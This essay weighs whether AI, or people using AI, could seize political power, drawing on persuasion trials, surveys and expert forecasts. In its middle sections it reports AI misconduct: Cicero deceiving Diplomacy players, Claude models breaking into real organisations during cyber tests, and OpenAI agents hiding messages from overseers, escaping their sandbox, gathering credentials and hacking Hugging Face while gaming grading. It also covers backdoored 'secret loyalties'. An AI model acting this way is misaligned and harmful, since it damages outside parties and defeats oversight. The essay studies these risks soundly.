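Technological autonomy is hard to imagine without something close to general intelligence, but replication can require much less. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem. As an example of social acumen, Critch and Krueger point out that Hitler's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust. But he also had a party, a police force and an army, so the example doesn't show that language alone is enough, though it does show how large its effects can be.

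Prepotence is also a much higher bar than political domination, since a machine could rule one country without transforming the Earth.

Seeking power, taking it and holding it require different things. To seek power, a system needs a goal that power would serve, or an instruction from someone who wants power. To take power, it has to persuade, deceive or force the people who currently have it. To hold power, it has to keep enough people obedient for years and discover plots in time to stop them. A system might be good at one of these and useless at the others, and people could supply whatever it lacks.

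### A negotiator that could only play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. No promise is binding, so a player who can't win allies, or can't tell when an ally is lying, usually loses.

In 2022 researchers at Meta published *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which describes a program called Cicero. One part of Cicero used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, and planned moves in response. A language model trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages to fit the plan. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's position.

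Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the human players, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

Cicero's developers had tried to make it honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found in *AI deception* that it had deceived its opponents. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and told Germany that England had believed the promise.

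Cicero was better at strategy than at diplomacy, so it had less of a politician's skill than it appears to. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen more games, in which Cicero consistently outplayed people, mainly because of its strategy, but had difficulty with both persuasion and deception. Its planning also depended on a map with a fixed list of legal moves. Cicero therefore shows that a machine without general intelligence can form and break alliances when somebody has already reduced politics to a game with fixed rules, but it could not have negotiated a real trade agreement.

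### How well language models persuade voters

General-purpose models can argue about real politics, and several large trials have measured how well they persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned some people to talk with a model that tried to change their minds, then compared their opinions with those of a control group.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements about British politics on a percentage scale. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points (41%) further than a fixed message written by the same model, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points and the message about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

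These figures don't show whether a model persuades better than people do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. On one of the two measures, the advertisements did slightly better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which models shifted opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. The two studies' results may differ because models improved, or because of the choice of issue and advertisement.

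Political power depends on what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI about a real petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect on behavior that matters to a campaign.

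In all these trials people sat down to a political conversation. Somebody who wanted to manipulate a country would probably prefer an assistant that slips its arguments into ordinary requests for help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. These are the estimated changes in the vote:

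| Method | Change in the vote |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation arguing against the person's view | 21 percentage points |

The 95% interval for hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero, or it may be large enough to decide a close election. The experimenters checked that the models could change people's minds about basic income in an open conversation, so the weak result doesn't mean that the models' arguments were bad.

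The 21-point effect is impressive, but a campaign could not expect to repeat it across a country, because voters can end the conversation, the effect would probably fade, and the other side can use the same models. It is also much easier to persuade people to support a policy than to give up control of their government. Häggström was right that language is a source of influence, but the models in the trials showed far less social acumen than Critch and Krueger had in mind.

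### Models that broke into real computers

Hacking is another way to gain control, and it doesn't require anybody's agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude's task was to find a secret on a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the organisations had not noticed the access.

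Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

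Anthropic saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and put most of the blame on how it had set up the tests.

OpenAI's case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. They shared what they discovered, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were stuck on problems that may have had no solution and were looking for answers to copy. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they continued for days without improving their scores.

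A day after the break-in became news, Persuasion published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* by Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford. Kaplan stressed that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Once free, he wrote, the model "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than setting itself new goals. Kaplan concluded that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, and that the people who give those instructions are responsible for any harm.

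Five weeks later, OpenAI's fuller account supported only part of this. No agent appears to have wanted freedom for its own sake, and OpenAI agreed that its usual safeguards would have made a great difference. In later tests, its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT made such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. But some agents had stopped working on their own problems and begun collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. One agent hesitated to attack an outside company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

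Kaplan's essay allows for this by calling any departure from instructions a bug. That is a reasonable name, but such bugs are exactly what people who fear losing control of AI are worried about. In an October interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan still called the idea of machines wiping out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". However, he distinguished agents from chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but can't bite. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, went further in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), calling the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem.

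The agents sought and gained access, but they didn't keep it for long. OpenAI cleared their first message board in early July without understanding what it was, and the agents had built another by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face a few days later. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it began stopping the tests. Anyone with the right password can control a computer, but a government depends on many people continuing to obey it, and they may refuse. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can take control of computers nobody meant them to have, but weak evidence about whether they could take control of a state.

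### Long-term plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect machines to be much worse at politics than at hacking. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from long-term ones, such as leading a country. We can judge a bridge design before building the bridge, but we have to wait years to see the results of a national strategy before we can judge it.

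Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence becomes less useful as plans get longer, because the world is too unpredictable. The best weather models are far better than a simple guess at predicting tomorrow's weather, but hardly better at predicting the weather several months away. In their view, a machine with a brilliant twenty-year plan would similarly have little advantage over an ordinary politician. They also cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men, on which doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, which is about 3 standard deviations above average.

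Training is also harder for long plans. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end and the reward comes only at the end. A plan with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but one with 1,000 steps succeeds only 0.004% of the time, which leaves the training algorithm with almost nothing to learn from.

Finally, Barak and Edelman think people are wrong to compare a machine with long-term goals to unaided humans, because its human opponents would have powerful short-term AI that could find security flaws and watch for attacks. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another that consists entirely of AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

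This is a strong argument against a machine that outwits humanity with a plan nobody can follow, but taking power does not always require such a plan. A coup usually succeeds or fails within days. Holding power takes years, but much of the work is short tasks, such as identifying who was at a demonstration. The Swedish figures come from people who won office by persuading other people, so we can learn little from them about a machine that could run a million conversations at once.

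Barak and Edelman also held that a machine with only short-term goals cannot, by design, aim to take over the world. They conceded in a footnote that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident. OpenAI's agents had short tasks, and some of them still drifted into gathering access for a group. This was far from a plan to rule, but it makes the distinction between short-term and long-term goals look less reliable. Some of the agents also joined the break-in after reading other agents' messages, which shows that AI helpers can be unreliable allies.

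### Idiot savants

Another sceptical argument is that a machine could be brilliant at its work but hopeless at conquering a country, which nobody trained it to do. On this view, every person and every complicated program has flaws, and developers find and fix the ones that affect a system's main job while the rest remain. Similarly, Bobby Fischer became world chess champion, and his belief in wild conspiracy theories did not weaken his chess.

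The usual reply is that companies will, for ordinary commercial reasons, train AI in many of the skills that conquest requires, such as planning, negotiating, protecting computer networks and running large organisations. These skills have far more in common with taking power than chess does.

Sceptics can argue that a machine would have to be close to the best at every skill needed to take power, because it would have rivals, including other machines. The winner of a triathlon would lose to a relay team of a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner. If specialised systems stay ahead in each field, a single machine may never be strong enough to defeat everybody else.

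The argument is convincing for chess engines and fairly convincing for the general-purpose models of 2026, which are excellent at mathematics but poor at interpreting images. But a flaw protects people only if it makes the attempt to take power fail. Plenty of dictators have believed absurd things and stayed in office for decades. A general-purpose model can also use specialised programs for tasks they do better.

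Flawed AI systems are likely to try to take power too early and fail, and people can then tighten their defences before a more capable system comes along. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Failures help only if people notice them, and two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

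### Checkpoints before extinction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, notes that one species can drive another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and finds that AI can't currently do any of these on its own. People build its power stations, make its chips and lay its cables, so a superintelligent machine would presumably want to keep people alive. It could do without them only after somebody had automated the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each major step towards that economy would give people a chance to see the danger coming and intervene, as would a move to give machines control of weapons of mass destruction.

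These are good reasons to think that extinction is not imminent, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the risk of political domination. Rulers have always controlled people they depended on for food, labour and soldiers. A machine that needed people to run its power stations would likewise have a reason to control them. Most of the checkpoints would come after a society had already lost political control.

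Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that a machine could manipulate people into doing its physical work. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. Such training may work against crude deception, but it is less clear that it would help against an open, well-argued conversation of the kind that moved opinion by 21 points.

They list mass surveillance, manipulation and misuse by authoritarian governments among the nearer dangers of AI. In these cases the ambition comes from people rather than the AI, as it does with military AI of limited intelligence, which they think could be just as worrying as a superintelligence.

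### People who use AI to take power

A would-be dictator normally needs a lot of help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse. They describe three ways it could happen:

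- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- Somebody with access to the training process could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden after governments and armies had adopted them.
- A small group, for example inside an AI company or a government, could keep for itself systems that are far better than anybody else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

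None of these cases requires a machine that wants power. In the first, the danger is that the machine is perfectly obedient. A soldier with no intentions of his own would have stormed the parliament, so computers' lack of intentions is less reassuring than Kaplan suggests. A reader commenting on Kaplan's essay similarly argued that once a state builds AI into its police and army, engineers can say they only built the system and officials can say they relied on it, leaving nobody accountable.

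The argument is still mostly a forecast, because nobody has yet carried out a coup like this. Davidson and colleagues mainly consider systems that outperform top experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Such systems would be well beyond a chess engine, but they would need to excel only in those fields. An armed drone that reliably fires on whoever its commander selects is a narrow system, and it could do part of what the troops in Moscow refused to do.

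A rebel commander would also have to get hold of such weapons, keep them supplied and stop loyal forces from disabling them. Governments can make this harder by dividing control of military AI among several people and having independent experts check it for hidden loyalties. Barak and Edelman's point applies here too, since AI will not help plotters much if their opponents have equally good AI.

### People who use AI to keep power

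The best evidence that narrow systems matter politically concerns governments already in office. Face recognition is among the narrowest kinds of AI. A program compares a face in a camera image with a set of stored faces and reports the closest matches. It can't hold a conversation, and it has no goals of its own.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, combines records of local protests in China with records of what local police forces bought. After unrest in an area, the police there bought more face-recognition AI, and later unrest declined. Protests might have died down anyway, so the economists also looked at the weather, because people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather produced less additional protest in areas where the police had bought more of the technology.

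Face recognition makes an existing apparatus of control cheaper and more effective. A secret police force without computers needs officers to follow suspects and informers to report on their neighbours, and any of them may be lazy, sympathetic or open to bribes. But the study doesn't show that face recognition alone keeps a government in power. China also has a large police force, a censored press and courts that answer to the ruling party, and the same software would have done little for a government without them.

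General-purpose models can extend this to what people write and say, by reading more messages than any staff of censors could. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for surveillance, cyberattacks, and research that could have led to biological weapons. A company can refuse such work only while it controls the model, so a government that runs its own copy doesn't need the company's permission.

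Step 3 is therefore false if "taking political power" includes people taking or keeping it with the help of machines. A narrower version is still plausible, in which a machine acting entirely for itself would need very broad abilities to win and keep control of a state. Even such a machine wouldn't need full general intelligence, because it could rule while being worse than people at many things unrelated to ruling.

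## Surveys and forecasts: how near experts think the danger is

Step 4 of the argument from narrow AI is that the danger of AI taking political power is distant. This could mean that a takeover is probably decades away, or that one almost certainly won't happen soon, and the two are easy to confuse. If the chance of a takeover were 2% every year, it would take about 34 years for one to become more likely than not, so a forecaster might give a date of around 2060. But the chance of a takeover within five years would already be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

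A danger is clearly imminent if it will more likely than not arrive within about five years, and clearly distant if the chance of it stays well below 1% for the next couple of decades. Many expert estimates fall in between. Most of them concern when general intelligence will arrive or how likely AI is to kill a large share of humanity. Survey researchers seldom ask when an AI, or people using one, might take control of a state.

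### Doubts about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a panel report on the future of the field. Of these, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

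This is good evidence that step 2 had respectable support in early 2025, but it concerns the route to general intelligence, not the date. Someone who expected a new idea to succeed within five years could have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes it as adding computing power and data. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning and of agents that work for hours with tools, which a respondent could have considered either scaling up or a new approach.

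Experts who doubt scaling can still be concerned about AI. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticised the industry's "vast investments in scaling" but also warned that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Dates for general intelligence

The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. These are the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

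| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figures for 2016 and the earlier date for 2022 come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), and the rest from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Respondents may have thought of things computers already do when asked about tasks, and of nurses and judges when asked about occupations.

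In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must use judgement to turn a few estimates from each respondent into a probability curve and to combine the curves. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2095, the average curve would stay at 50% for sixty years, and a single "50% date" would describe nobody's opinion.

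Quoting 2047 as what experts believe would be a mistake, because the same survey's combined forecast also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Even in 2023, researchers as a group did not treat general intelligence as safely remote.

The title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* sums up the results of the 2024 survey.

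More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it began. In April and May 2026 the panel considered a demanding definition of general intelligence. An AI system on sale to the public would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

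The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

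Some experts expect much faster progress. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports predictions that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. An AI might be able to take political power long before it outperformed most professionals in every office job, so even if a forecast for general intelligence is correct, the danger could begin earlier.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

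In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that was asked almost the same question before a talk. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, presumably because people who go to such events are already worried.

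In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the likelihood of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall expert figures, along with forecasts by four leading AI models.

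| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems far more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, seeing one another's reasoning in between. The paper reports that they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, severe damage to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation would also count.

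Much of the gap comes from this lower threshold. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), compared with well under 1% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

None of these figures measures the probability of political domination. The LEAP table would not count a machine that took over a government without killing anybody, and a machine that ruled a single country might not count as permanent disempowerment. Centralised power was one of the 24 risks, and the experts still estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe at above 10% when they assumed sensible precautions. Nearly a quarter of them listed it among their three greatest concerns.

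LEAP's most relevant question was about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia currently count as authoritarian on a widely used index. The median expert expected no real change, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected more such cases pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, so they were mainly worried about people using AI to rule.

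### Forecasts and outcomes

In Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Three of them show the pattern:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
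| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd cites OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The median researcher's forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. The LEAP panel had also been divided about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

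Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but allowing six to eighteen months for what they predicted in the next six would have produced good forecasts.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, rates only one of the five famous predictions that had come due by September 2026 as correct. AI did reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But Elon Musk was wrong that it would be smarter than any human that year, and Geoffrey Hinton was wrong that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately picks attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

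Todd's comparisons are themselves biased, because they mostly cover things driven by the same fast trend. Better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue, so several forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake. Although forecasters underestimated what models would be able to do, Todd notes that most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

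### From benchmarks to takeover

Forecasters can predict a benchmark score by extending a trend, and they find out within months whether they were right. A takeover also depends on whether models seek power, how well people defend their institutions, and whether anyone intervenes in time. No such takeover has ever happened, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one.

Todd's results are still a reason to give more weight to LEAP's rapid-progress estimates. The median expert's estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow, but even with rapid progress it is only 1%. The panel answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins and before that autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, so its members may give higher figures now.

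More discussion may not bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for questions whose answers could change one another's minds. Both groups had considered the same arguments, but the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

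AI models may become better forecasters than people, but it is unclear how much this would help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on more unusual ones. Estimates for 2050 from the four models in the table varied considerably, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

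### The warnings of autumn 2026

Some AI developers had become far more alarmed than the median expert. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%.

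Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month, and leaders of other AI companies joined him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that they wanted to give government regulation time to catch up. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei himself spoke more vaguely in September 2025 of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

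Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This comes close to denying step 4 outright, although "high" could mean 15% or 60%.

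Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's agents fit this description when they broke into another company's computers to look for answers. Employees of AI companies have mainly stressed speed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them warned that automated AI research might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before gives their warning some support.

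These reasons explain why powerful AI would be dangerous better than they explain why it would take over within three years. A takeover that soon would also require models to quickly become able to take and keep power, and people to fail to stop them. But the warnings count against step 4 even if they are wrong about the date, because even a one-in-twenty chance that Christiano is right would mean the danger is not distant.

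In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer from this how probable they think a catastrophe is, because someone who thinks it fairly unlikely can still want a slowdown.

### Do company leaders profit from alarm?

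Critics reply that AI companies stand to gain from such warnings. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which attracts investors, and large companies may find strict rules easier to follow than their smaller rivals do. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that experts questioned the case for a slowdown and that China called it a "Cold War tactic".

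The charge is a good reason not to accept a chief executive's estimate on trust, especially when the company withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. But it is weak evidence that the estimate is too high, because the same companies also have an interest in appearing safe to customers and regulators. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives express more fear in private than in the press.

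The charge also fits some people much better than others. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to speak. Irving has been chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI. The academics whose median estimate was 5% in 2023 mostly had no product to promote.

A better objection is that people who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to work on it, which partly explains why they agree. Insiders know more about unreleased models but are no more representative than the audience at Harvard. The LEAP panel is less exposed to both problems, and its estimates are much lower.

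### The case for slower change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the world gradually. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings, jobs and management, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

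They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a more capable model becomes dangerous mainly when people give it authority, and that people can limit the danger by restricting its access, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it down. If they are right, we can expect decades of warning before any machine could rule, even though Todd found that capabilities have advanced astonishingly fast.

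So far, the economy has behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They also made a more specific prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction has done less well, because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the persuasion trials have not refuted it.

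They still hold this view but have since clarified it. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of general intelligence was built, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and put into use soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

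In the joint statement, the argument for slow change depends on a condition that the forecasts leave very uncertain. Slow adoption also offers less protection against break-ins like those in July, because the agents used access that nobody had decided to give them. And it depends on people being reluctant to adopt the technology. Hospitals have good reasons to hesitate over an unreliable system, but a government afraid of protests may not, and Chinese police forces bought more face recognition soon after unrest.
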